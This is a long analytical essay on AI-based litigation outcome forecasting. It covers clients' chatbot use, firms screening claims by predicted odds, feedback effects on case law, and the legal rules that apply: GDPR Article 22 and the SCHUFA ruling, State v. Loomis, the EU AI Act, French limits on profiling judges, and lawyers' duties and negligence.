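Many clients now consult a chatbot before they call a lawyer. *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) cites a survey by the legal software company Clio in which nearly a quarter of American adults had used AI to answer a legal question, and 46% said they would ask AI before contacting a lawyer.

The attorneys in Law360's article say that clients' use of AI has made cases harder to resolve, partly because it introduces irrelevant case law. *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026) describes an Ohio firm whose clients say what outcome they expect based on AI advice, even when their lawyers disagree. An employment lawyer in Ontario says some clients want to bring legally invalid claims because of what a chatbot told them. Both firms now cover the use of AI in their agreements with new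 clients.

These accounts are testimony, and nobody in them measured whether clients who use chatbots settle less often than clients who don't. Lawyers are likely to remember the client who argued and forget the one whose chatbot gave sensible advice. They would also never meet someone who dropped a hopeless claim after asking a chatbot. Clients can also be unrealistic without using a chatbot. Workers who came to the Mexico City court before hiring a lawyer put their chance of winning at 89%.

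A chatbot can also mislead a client without making a legal error. Davies, a practising lawyer, gives the example of a business owner who asks whether a late shipment lets her cancel a contract. The chatbot may find the right clause, but a lawyer would also ask what she told the supplier when she learned of the delay. A forecast based on her first description would be just as unreliable as the chatbot's answer.

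### Would people act on a chatbot's advice?

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) tested how willing people are to act on such advice. They collected answers from lawyers and GPT-4o to 18 short legal questions about traffic, planning and property law in the UK. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9.

When 50 participants didn't know who had written the answers, they rated GPT-4o's 7.2 on average and the lawyers' 6.7. In a second experiment, 78 people also preferred GPT-4o's answers, by 7.1 to 6.8. Another 50 people, who were told the source, rated the two about equally. In a third experiment, people could tell GPT-4o's answers from the lawyers' more often than chance.

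Some of the answers show why confidence is a poor guide. One question mentioned the "Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated the name as if it were a real statute, while the lawyer worked out which act the person probably meant. A reader with no legal training would struggle to see that the lawyer's answer was better.

The differences in the ratings are small, and people who say they would act on advice may not act on it. The lawyers worked unpaid and couldn't ask questions, which is much of what a client pays for. None of the answers gave odds, either. But people may trust software more with forecasts than with other legal work. In *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy review studies in which people value AI mainly for accuracy and consistency, and humans for empathy and discretion. In one study, people doubted that a "robot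 lawyer" could be creative but thought it could predict cases.

A client who trusts a chatbot's estimate of an 80% chance of winning will judge the lawyer's estimate of 60% against it. The lawyer should find out about the chatbot's estimate early and ask what facts the client typed in, since the estimates may differ because the client left something out.

### Which claims find a lawyer

Many American claimants can't afford hourly fees, so their claim goes ahead only if a firm will take it for a share of the award. Suppose a firm takes a third and would spend $30,000 on a claim worth $150,000. It needs at least a 60% chance of winning to cover its costs on average. The client pays nothing after a loss and so would sue even with a 40% chance, but the firm would decline the case if the forecast were 55%.

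If a law firm takes a third of any award, a $2 million claim that costs $100,000 to bring breaks even at a 15% chance of winning. A firm that can forecast awards therefore has good reason to look for a few very large claims, even risky ones. Lawyers for insurers say this is happening. One says in PYMNTS's *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (2026) that plaintiffs' firms use AI to flag the cases most likely to bring enormous verdicts and then concentrate on them. The same article says AI also makes it cheaper to build cases that weren't worth the expense before, so lawyers might take more small claims too.

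Rabb (2026), in *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving up Verdicts, Settlements*, reports similar complaints, for example that firms test their arguments on online mock juries of up to 1,200 people and search data for sympathetic courts and jurors. Insurers and their lawyers say firms do this to push up awards and settlement demands.

These accounts are also testimony, and they come from people who pay the awards or defend those who do. They don't show that AI caused the increases. An award could also rise because the firm found evidence of a serious injury that an insurer would once have undervalued.

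A firm that screens claims with a model will learn about only some of the model's mistakes. If the model is too optimistic, the firm takes weak claims and loses them, but if it is too pessimistic, the firm turns away good claims and never finds out how they would have ended. The firm could check for this second kind of mistake by taking a small random sample of the claims just below its cut-off. Litigation funders face the same problem.

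### Claims with no precedent

*Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity*, a chapter by Charlotte Alexander, is mainly about new kinds of claim. In a California case from 2005, a woman called Emily sought child support from her former partner Elisa for twins conceived by artificial insemination during their relationship. The statute used the words "mother" and "father", and no California court had decided such a case. The state's Supreme Court reasoned by analogy from cases about other unusual families and ordered Elisa to pay.

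Alexander expects that a forecasting tool would have given Emily's claim a very low score, because software reasons poorly by analogy. That reason is less convincing now that language models can do a lot of legal reasoning. But a model that forecasts from the outcomes of similar cases would still have had no similar cases to use, and a firm could easily treat an uncertain forecast as a reason to refuse the case.

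Lawyers screened claims this way before they had software. In research from 2014 and 2015, Alexander and two co-authors found that employment lawyers had become pessimistic about discrimination claims and moved to unpaid wage claims, which were easier to prove. Some people with good discrimination claims couldn't find a lawyer. Software might make this worse by giving every firm the same pessimistic estimate.

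Prediction could also help unusual claimants find lawyers. A Florida injury lawyer discovered by accident that many clients had unpaid overtime claims, and built one of the country's busiest practices in that area. Lawyers might use a model to look for other neglected claims. Firms could also use safe cases to balance the risk of unusual ones. Alexander says it is an open question whether unusual claimants will end up with more lawyers or fewer.

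### How forecasts could slow the law down

The larger worry is that the effect feeds on itself. Alexander calls this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the law's outputs become its inputs.

Suppose courts have ruled on 20 claims of a new kind and claimants won 4, so a model predicts a 20% chance of winning for the next claim. Judges have since become more sympathetic, and claimants would now win half the time. But every firm in the area uses the model and refuses claims below 40%, so nobody files. Courts make no new rulings, and next year's model, trained on the same 20 cases, still predicts 20%.

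Without a shared forecast, lawyers' guesses would vary more. If the more optimistic lawyers brought 10 claims and won 5, a record of 4 wins in 20 claims would become 9 in 30, and the forecast would rise from 20% to 30%. Lawyers' overconfidence costs their clients money, but it also gives courts a chance to reconsider old rulings.

Stiglitz makes a similar argument but thinks learning would slow down rather than stop. Some lawyers want to change the law and will bring cases they expect to lose, as Thurgood Marshall did, and government lawyers may do the same. Losing smaller cases may matter more, because courts develop the law mostly by deciding that an earlier ruling doesn't quite fit new facts. Few campaigners would pay to find out whether a 30-day deadline for complaining about faulty goods applies to software updates.

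Claims that are almost certain to win can also disappear from the record, because the defendant has a strong reason to settle. Courts then write fewer of the explanations of the law that other people need to plan their affairs. Stiglitz also worries about the effect on judges, citing Chief Justice John Roberts's remark in March 2026 that ruling against a confident prediction might take "a great deal of courage".

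The decline in rulings would partly correct itself. With fewer and less informative rulings to train on, forecasts would get worse, the two sides would disagree more often, and more cases would go to trial. Stiglitz accepts this possibility but sees no guarantee that the resulting balance would be healthy. Nobody has yet measured the effect, and settlements and private arbitration were already reducing the number of rulings before this software existed.

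### Can courts control the forecasts?

Stiglitz proposes that courts manage prediction by controlling the data it depends on. American federal appeals courts already differ in when they name the judges who will hear a case. One in Washington, D.C. names them about two months before the hearing, partly to encourage settlements, while three others wait until the morning of the hearing. A court that wanted fewer settlements could announce the names later. Courts could also make individual judges harder to model by issuing unsigned opinions or not publishing dissents, as several European courts do.

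Courts could easily change when they announce the judge's name, but this would do little in trial courts, where the parties usually learn it early. In Lera and colleagues' data, the judge's record also added little to the accuracy of predictions. Unsigned opinions would have a serious drawback, because the public would find it harder to hold judges to their earlier reasoning. Withholding data could also favour large firms and insurers, which have their own records of past settlements.

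Alexander's proposals are aimed more at the people who build and use the tools. Developers could give extra weight to unusual claims that succeeded, and firms could agree never to reject a client because of a score alone. The extra weight would make the forecasts less calibrated, so a client deciding whether to settle should see the unadjusted forecast. The rule for firms is sensible but weak, because a busy lawyer can glance at a file and then follow the score.

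### People without lawyers

Without a forecast, many people would get no legal advice. Alexander cites a 2017 study in which 71% of low-income American households had faced a civil legal problem in the past year, and 86% of those problems received inadequate legal help or none. A tenant who learns that people in the same position usually win might go to court instead of moving out. But few tools exist for such cases, because state court records are often hard to obtain and defending tenants against eviction brings in little money.

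The Mexico City trial gives the best evidence that forecasts can help. In its third phase, Sadka and colleagues gave forecasts to dismissed workers who had come to the court for information before hiring a lawyer. Within two months, 39% of workers without a forecast had settled, and receiving one raised that share by about 6 percentage points. Workers who received a forecast were also 7% less likely to report that they lacked food or couldn't pay for basic services.

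In the first two phases, the extra settlements seem to have replaced more losses than wins. Workers with a forecast were 7.3% less likely to lose in a ruling, but only 0.4% less likely to win in one. The typical worker ended up with more money.

The forecasts were low partly because workers had fared badly under the existing system. On average, they had collected only about half of the legal minimum, and more than half of those who won in court recovered nothing, often because employers hid their assets. Training a model on those cases builds in the assumption that employers will keep avoiding payment. Each worker may be right to take a small settlement, but employers then learn that avoiding payment is profitable.

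In the first phase, the printed sheet showed the legal minimum next to the forecast, which was a sensible way to deal with this. A worker could compare what the employer owed with what similar workers had received, and decide whether the difference was worth pursuing.

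## Who answers for a decision based on a score

A dismissed worker who sees a forecast can decide how much to trust it, but someone whom a law firm turns away because of a low forecast may never learn that there was one. If the forecast was wrong, the firm can blame the software, and the vendor can say that it only supplied data. In 2023 the European Union's highest court rejected much the same argument from a company that sells credit scores.

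### The company that only supplied a probability

SCHUFA, a private German company, sells lenders risk scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman identified in court papers as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

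The dispute concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has such an effect.

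The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble includes "a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The judges therefore read the word broadly enough to cover calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that software alone had calculated OQ's score. As for its effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The judges concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

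The court asked whether SCHUFA's calculation was automated, rather than whether the bank's refusal was. Even if a bank employee had signed every refusal by hand, SCHUFA would still have been making automated decisions as long as the employee nearly always refused people with low scores. The ruling is a serious problem for the "only data" position, which relies on a person making the final decision.

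The judges also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. Someone subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" from whoever made it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded this from SCHUFA, which had the information. She could at most have demanded it from the bank, which generally wouldn't have had it.

The ruling didn't ban credit scores, because Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised this one.

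### What the critics object to

In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot welcomes the ruling but finds it hard to apply. One bank may refuse everyone below a cut-off while another treats the score as a minor factor, so the same score counts as a decision only at the first bank. SCHUFA has to give people certain information before it processes their data, but at that point it may not know which kind of bank will buy the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision, and points to an American law that makes credit agencies disclose scores however they are later used.

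In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, Ruth Boardman and Nils Lölfing of the law firm Bird & Bird call the ruling's factual premise "questionable". They report that credit agencies' contracts typically tell lenders not to decide on the score alone. But a contract is weak evidence of what a bank does in practice, and an agency has every reason to include that clause. They are more convincing when they say that the ruling doesn't cover every predictive tool. If lenders give real weight to other factors, issuing the score isn't a decision under Article 22.

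Before the ruling, the court's Advocate General, an adviser who gives an independent opinion on the case, proposed a test that would have answered part of this criticism. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the test required the lender to draw strongly on the score "in accordance with consistent practice". The CJEU's final wording omits that phrase, although the court's reasoning still depends on what banks usually did.

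As in the bail trials, agreeing with a score doesn't prove reliance on it. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 90 of those 95 based on their payslips alone, the score changed five outcomes. The CJEU could accept the Wiesbaden court's finding, but a court examining legal software would need evidence of what lawyers did before they bought it or in cases where they didn't see the score.

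### Refusing every claim below 40%

Suppose a law firm, an insurer and a public legal aid body all buy the same outcome prediction. Each refuses every claim with a forecast chance of winning below 40%, and nobody reads the refused files. Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends first on who is claiming. The GDPR protects individuals, so a woman injured in a car crash has rights under it, but the supplier in the running example has none if it is a company.

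The vendor could argue that its product differs from SCHUFA's because a credit score evaluates a person, while an outcome prediction evaluates a claim and forecasts what a court will do. This argument has some force, because the CJEU relied partly on the fact that credit scoring is "profiling", meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. But Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", so it doesn't require profiling. A model that predicts the woman's award from her injuries, job and earnings also seems to be at least partly about her.

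Refusal by software is plainly a decision in all three cases, and it is solely automated. The effect on the claimant varies.

| Who refuses | What she loses | Significant effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal aid body | Perhaps her only way of getting a lawyer | Almost certainly |
| Insurer | The payment, unless she sues | Usually, and more clearly if the claim is large |
| Law firm | One possible lawyer | Depends on whether another firm would take the case |

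The answer for the law firm could change as more firms buy the software. If one firm refuses a woman, she can try another. But if all ten firms in the area use the same product with the same cut-off, she can expect the other nine to refuse her too, and the vendor's role begins to resemble SCHUFA's.

The organisations might rely on one of the exceptions. A legal aid body would look for a statute authorising automated refusals. An insurer or law firm might ask for explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, and Boardman and Lölfing point out that someone who would suffer for withholding it isn't choosing freely. If a decision is based on consent or is necessary for a contract, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

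The rules on automated decisions are stricter for injury claims, because these claims depend on medical records. The GDPR generally lets organisations use health data when they need it for legal claims, but Article 22 allows solely automated decisions based on that data only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest. An insurer therefore can't let software alone refuse injury claims just because it needs the medical records to handle them.

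The simplest solution is to have a person decide. Under guidelines that European data protection regulators revised in 2018, that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the software's result doesn't qualify. Suppose a legal aid officer reviews 120 refusals in six hours, each with a forty-page file. In three minutes per case, the officer can check the claimant's name and the score but not much else. An officer who spends half an hour on each case, can telephone the claimant and grants some of the claims is much more likely to qualify.

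Even that may protect only the organisation that employs the officer. If officers at most of the vendor's customers still refuse nearly everyone who scores below 40%, the vendor's calculation of the score could still count as an automated decision. On the CJEU's reasoning, human review helps the vendor only if it reduces the score's influence on the decision.

### What has changed since

In February 2025 the CJEU strengthened the right to an explanation in a case about the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The judges ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the agency had used the data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The account could explain how different data would have changed the result. The injured woman,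 for example, might learn that she would have scored 52% with a medical report from the week of the crash, a report she may be able to get. If the agency claims a trade secret, it has to show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

The European Commission wants to relax Article 22. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes the Commission's proposal as a move away from the general ban on solely automated decisions. The member states seem less keen. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among them appeared to drop the change. The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, agreed its position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl writes in *Mehr KI-Training,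 weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Parliament is expected to settle its position in February, and the two can negotiate only after that. The existing Article 22 applies until they finish.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose changes to these rules took effect in February 2026, organisations can generally let software make significant decisions. They must tell the person, listen to any objection and offer human review. The stricter approach survives mainly for sensitive data such as medical records, so an insurer that uses those records to refuse injury claims would gain little from the change. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so the three-minute review is as doubtful in the UK as in Germany. The SCHUFA ruling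 doesn't bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

### A sentence in Wisconsin

American courts have dealt with a similar question under different law. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in it. A commercial program called COMPAS scored him as a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the score when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the score because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

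In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, which the trial judge had said would have been the same without COMPAS. The court said judges may consider such a score but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The score also can't be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence on their own. Anyone who gives a judge the score must attach written warnings, including that the method is secret and that the score describes groups rather than individuals.

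The Wisconsin court and the CJEU both asked how much the score mattered. The CJEU relied on a pattern across many loan applications, while the Wisconsin court relied on the judge's own explanation of one defendant's sentence. However, the war crimes experiment suggested that judges may not mention what swayed them.

The "independently support" test is also weak. Suppose a judge could reasonably give a defendant anything from four to six years, and gives six because the score is high but would have given four if it were low. The other facts of the case support six years, so the sentence passes the test, even though the defendant will spend two extra years in prison because of the score. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. An appeal court would probably struggle to tell from a transcript which the judge had done.

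The two courts also treated secrecy differently. Loomis could check the answers and records that went into COMPAS, but the court didn't make the company reveal how the program weighed them. The court in OQ's case gave people in her position a way to get that information. A lawyer has more reason than either court to insist on having it, because a client can't usefully discuss a 60% forecast with someone who doesn't know where it came from.

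### Software for judges under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates some of this software before anyone uses it. It classes systems as "high-risk" if they have certain purposes. These systems are allowed, but their providers must test them, document them and design them for human oversight. They include systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case, and similar systems for alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

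These rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amendment to the Act that came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 and cites delays in writing the technical standards as one reason.

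The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of what the court category covers. A program that reads the facts of a case and suggests relevant precedents to the judge is high-risk, and so is one that drafts a ruling from the outcomes of similar cases, but a keyword search engine is not. By that reasoning, a model that analysed the file and gave the judge a 60% forecast would probably be high-risk, even if it recommended nothing. The guidelines aren't binding, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* says the final version won't be either.

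The Act has its own version of the "only data" argument. A listed system isn't classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it doesn't "materially influence the outcome" of a decision, as Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Under the Commission's draft, this exemption is narrow. A provider can't obtain it just by requiring a person to approve the output, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The exemption is never available for systems that profile people. The Act also names automation bias and requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of it.

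The court category doesn't cover private lawyers. The Commission's draft explains that parties and their representatives don't act on a judge's behalf, so the supplier's lawyer could use a forecast that would be high-risk if the judge used it. This is reasonable for the supplier, which can question its lawyer or hire another, but less reassuring for the injured woman whom ten firms refuse, since the forecast may keep her claim from ever reaching a judge. If legal aid counts as an essential public service, a legal aid body might come under a different category, which covers systems that decide who is eligible for such services.

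### France protects the judges

A French justice reform law of March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their jobs. The penalty can reach five years in prison and a €300,000 fine. French companies can still predict outcomes, such as the size of an award, from the facts of a case, but they can't sell a page showing that a named judge refuses 69% of a certain kind of application. Such pages are ordinary products in London and New York.

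France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban. It accepted that profiles of judges could lead to pressure on them and to litigants choosing courts strategically, either of which could distort how the courts work. Both dangers are real, but the ban has drawbacks. It blocks statistics that could help the public discover a judge's bias as well as help litigants avoid that judge. An experienced Paris lawyer can still advise clients from twenty years' memory of a judge's rulings, while a newcomer can't buy a substitute. The ban also doesn't help a claimant refused because of a forecast that never used the judge's name.

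### What the lawyer has to tell the client

Data protection law regulates decisions made by software, while lawyers' professional rules specify who must make a decision. Most states have adopted the American Bar Association's Model Rules with changes. Rule 1.2(a) requires a lawyer to follow the client's decision on whether to settle. Rule 1.4 requires the lawyer to explain matters well enough for the client to make informed decisions. Rule 2.1 requires independent professional judgement and candid advice, which may cover moral and economic considerations as well as law.

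So only the supplier can decide whether to take the $250,000, not its lawyer or the software. The supplier can still choose to base that decision on the forecast, because the commentary to Rule 1.2 allows a client to authorise specific steps in advance. For example, it could instruct its lawyer to accept $240,000 or more if the forecast falls below 55%. The lawyer can rely on that instruction until circumstances change materially, and then has to consult the supplier again.

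Under Formal Opinion 512, which the ABA's ethics committee issued in July 2024, a lawyer doesn't have to tell a client about every use of generative AI, but should consult the client when its output will influence a significant decision. The committee's example is a lawyer who relies on it to evaluate potential litigation outcomes. The committee reasons that a client would want to know whether the lawyer is exercising independent judgement or deferring to a tool. The opinion doesn't cover statistical models built on docket records, but the same reasoning applies to them, so it would be strange to require a lawyer to disclose a chatbot's 60% estimate but not a docket model's.

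In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority's code has much the same effect. Solicitors must act only on proper instructions, give clients information in a way they can understand, and ensure that clients can make informed decisions about their options. Solicitors also remain accountable for work done by the people they supervise.

Telling the client only that the software predicts 60% would not satisfy these duties. The supplier's lawyer might say: "The software gives us a 60% chance, based on about 200 disputes of this kind. I'd put it nearer 40%, because our warehouse manager has changed her account and the forecast doesn't reflect that." The client can then ask how sure the lawyer is about the manager. The rules are less clear on whether lawyers must mention a forecast they read but gave no weight, since they discard many things they read. But a client choosing between $250,000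 and a trial would probably want to know that the two estimates differed by 20 points, and mentioning it takes a minute.

These duties may matter most where a lawyer's interests differ from the client's, as they did for the private lawyers in Mexico City. Someone other than the client may also be paying the lawyer, as insurers often do for the drivers they insure. Rule 5.4(c) bars whoever pays from directing the lawyer's judgement. An insurer can set its own limit on what it will pay, but it can't order the driver's lawyer to advise whatever the software recommends.

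### Could following the forecast be negligent, or ignoring it?

A client who sues a lawyer for negligence generally has to show that the lawyer fell below the standard of a reasonably careful lawyer and that this caused a loss. Losing the case isn't enough to prove negligence, because about four in ten clients will lose even when their lawyers recommend trial based on a sound forecast of a 60% chance of winning.

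Following a forecast could be negligent if the lawyer had information that should have changed it. A lawyer who knows that the client backdated a key invoice, and still bases advice on the software's 65% forecast, can't defend that advice by pointing to the software. Failing to check a forecast could also be careless. Lawyers can't verify a 60% forecast of a single trial the way they can verify a citation by reading the case, but they can check that the vendor tested the product on similar cases, that someone entered the facts correctly, and that the cases the software presents as similar really are.

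The danger may be greater when a firm turns someone away. In *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980), a woman in Minnesota asked a lawyer about suing over treatment that had left her husband paralysed. The lawyer said he didn't think they had a case, without looking at the medical records or warning her about the deadline for suing. She didn't consult anyone else until the following year, and the deadline passed. The couple won about $650,000 from the firm, although it had never agreed to represent them. A firm that writes "you don't have a case" to everyone whose claim scores below 40% takes the same risk with each letter. It would be safer to write that the firm can't take the claim, that another lawyer may disagree and that a deadline applies.

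At present, it seems unlikely that a lawyer would be negligent for not using a forecast at all, because many competent lawyers don't use one. But common practice isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court considered two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm. Neither had a working radio, so their captains had missed weather forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the court held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

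To rely on this comparison, a client would have to prove that the product was cheap and its predictions were good, as the radio and the storm warnings were. A prediction in the middle of the range is a much weaker warning than those were. A claim would be more plausible if the lawyer had ignored a near-certain prediction in a type of case where the product had a good record.

The client would also have to show that knowing the forecast would have changed its decision. Suppose the supplier's lawyer thinks the chance of winning is 80%, never mentions the software's 60% and advises refusing the $250,000 offer. The supplier loses after spending $30,000 on the trial. Even at 60%, the trial was worth $270,000 after costs, so a client interested only in the average return would have refused anyway. If the trial had cost $80,000, it would have been worth only $220,000 at 60%. The supplier could then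 argue that it would have settled and been $330,000 better off, but it would still have to persuade a court that it would have believed the software over its own lawyer.

Many American courts don't hold a lawyer liable for a reasonable judgement on a debatable point. In *Moy v Pettman Smith* (2005), Britain's highest court cleared a barrister who had advised a client to refuse an offer at the door of the court without setting out all the risks behind that advice. A lawyer who has a forecast and a week to consider it may find it harder to justify not telling the client the odds. A short note explaining why the lawyer departed from the forecast would help, provided somebody could check the reason.

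### Blame without control

All these rules hold a person responsible, whether the judge, the reviewer or the lawyer. Critics object that this person can be blamed for a result they had no real power over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the system's makers.

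*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the requirement can make matters worse, because it gives officials a reason to adopt a flawed tool and shifts responsibility for its errors onto the staff who use it. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show that the planned oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

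This objection is strong for the insurer's employee who can't offer more than the software's range without permission. A court may later find that the employee's offer underpaid the claimant, but the employee had no power to make a better one. The legal aid officer with three minutes per file is in a similar position, because the officer can change a refusal but doesn't have time to find out which refusals are wrong.

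It is much weaker for the supplier's lawyer, who can read the file, question the warehouse manager, ask the vendor how it tested the product, and stop using it. Liability can also lead lawyers to seek more control, since a lawyer who may have to pay for a bad forecast has a reason to demand calibration figures before signing a subscription. A large firm has the bargaining power to get them, but an employee who follows a fixed script does not.

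The lawyer's control also has limits. A docket model built on millions of cases can be wrong in ways no lawyer could detect from one file, for instance because the developer coded private settlements as losses. Only the vendor can find and correct that error. Wilburn's answer is that Predict.Law licenses a tool to licensed attorneys, but this leaves the consequences with the people least able to discover the error. SCHUFA's customers were in the same position, which is one reason the CJEU looked beyond them to SCHUFA, which had calculated the score.

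Responsibility could depend on who made each choice. The vendor chose the data and the method, and should answer for a model that is badly calibrated for the cases it was sold for. The partners chose to buy it and set the cut-off at 40%. ABA Rule 5.1 already requires partners to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their firm has measures in place to keep its lawyers within the rules, and English regulators can discipline firms as well as individuals. The lawyer who met the client should answer for missing a forged record. If the firm turns away hundreds of good claims because of the cut-off, the partners who set it are more responsible than the trainee who sent the rejection letters.
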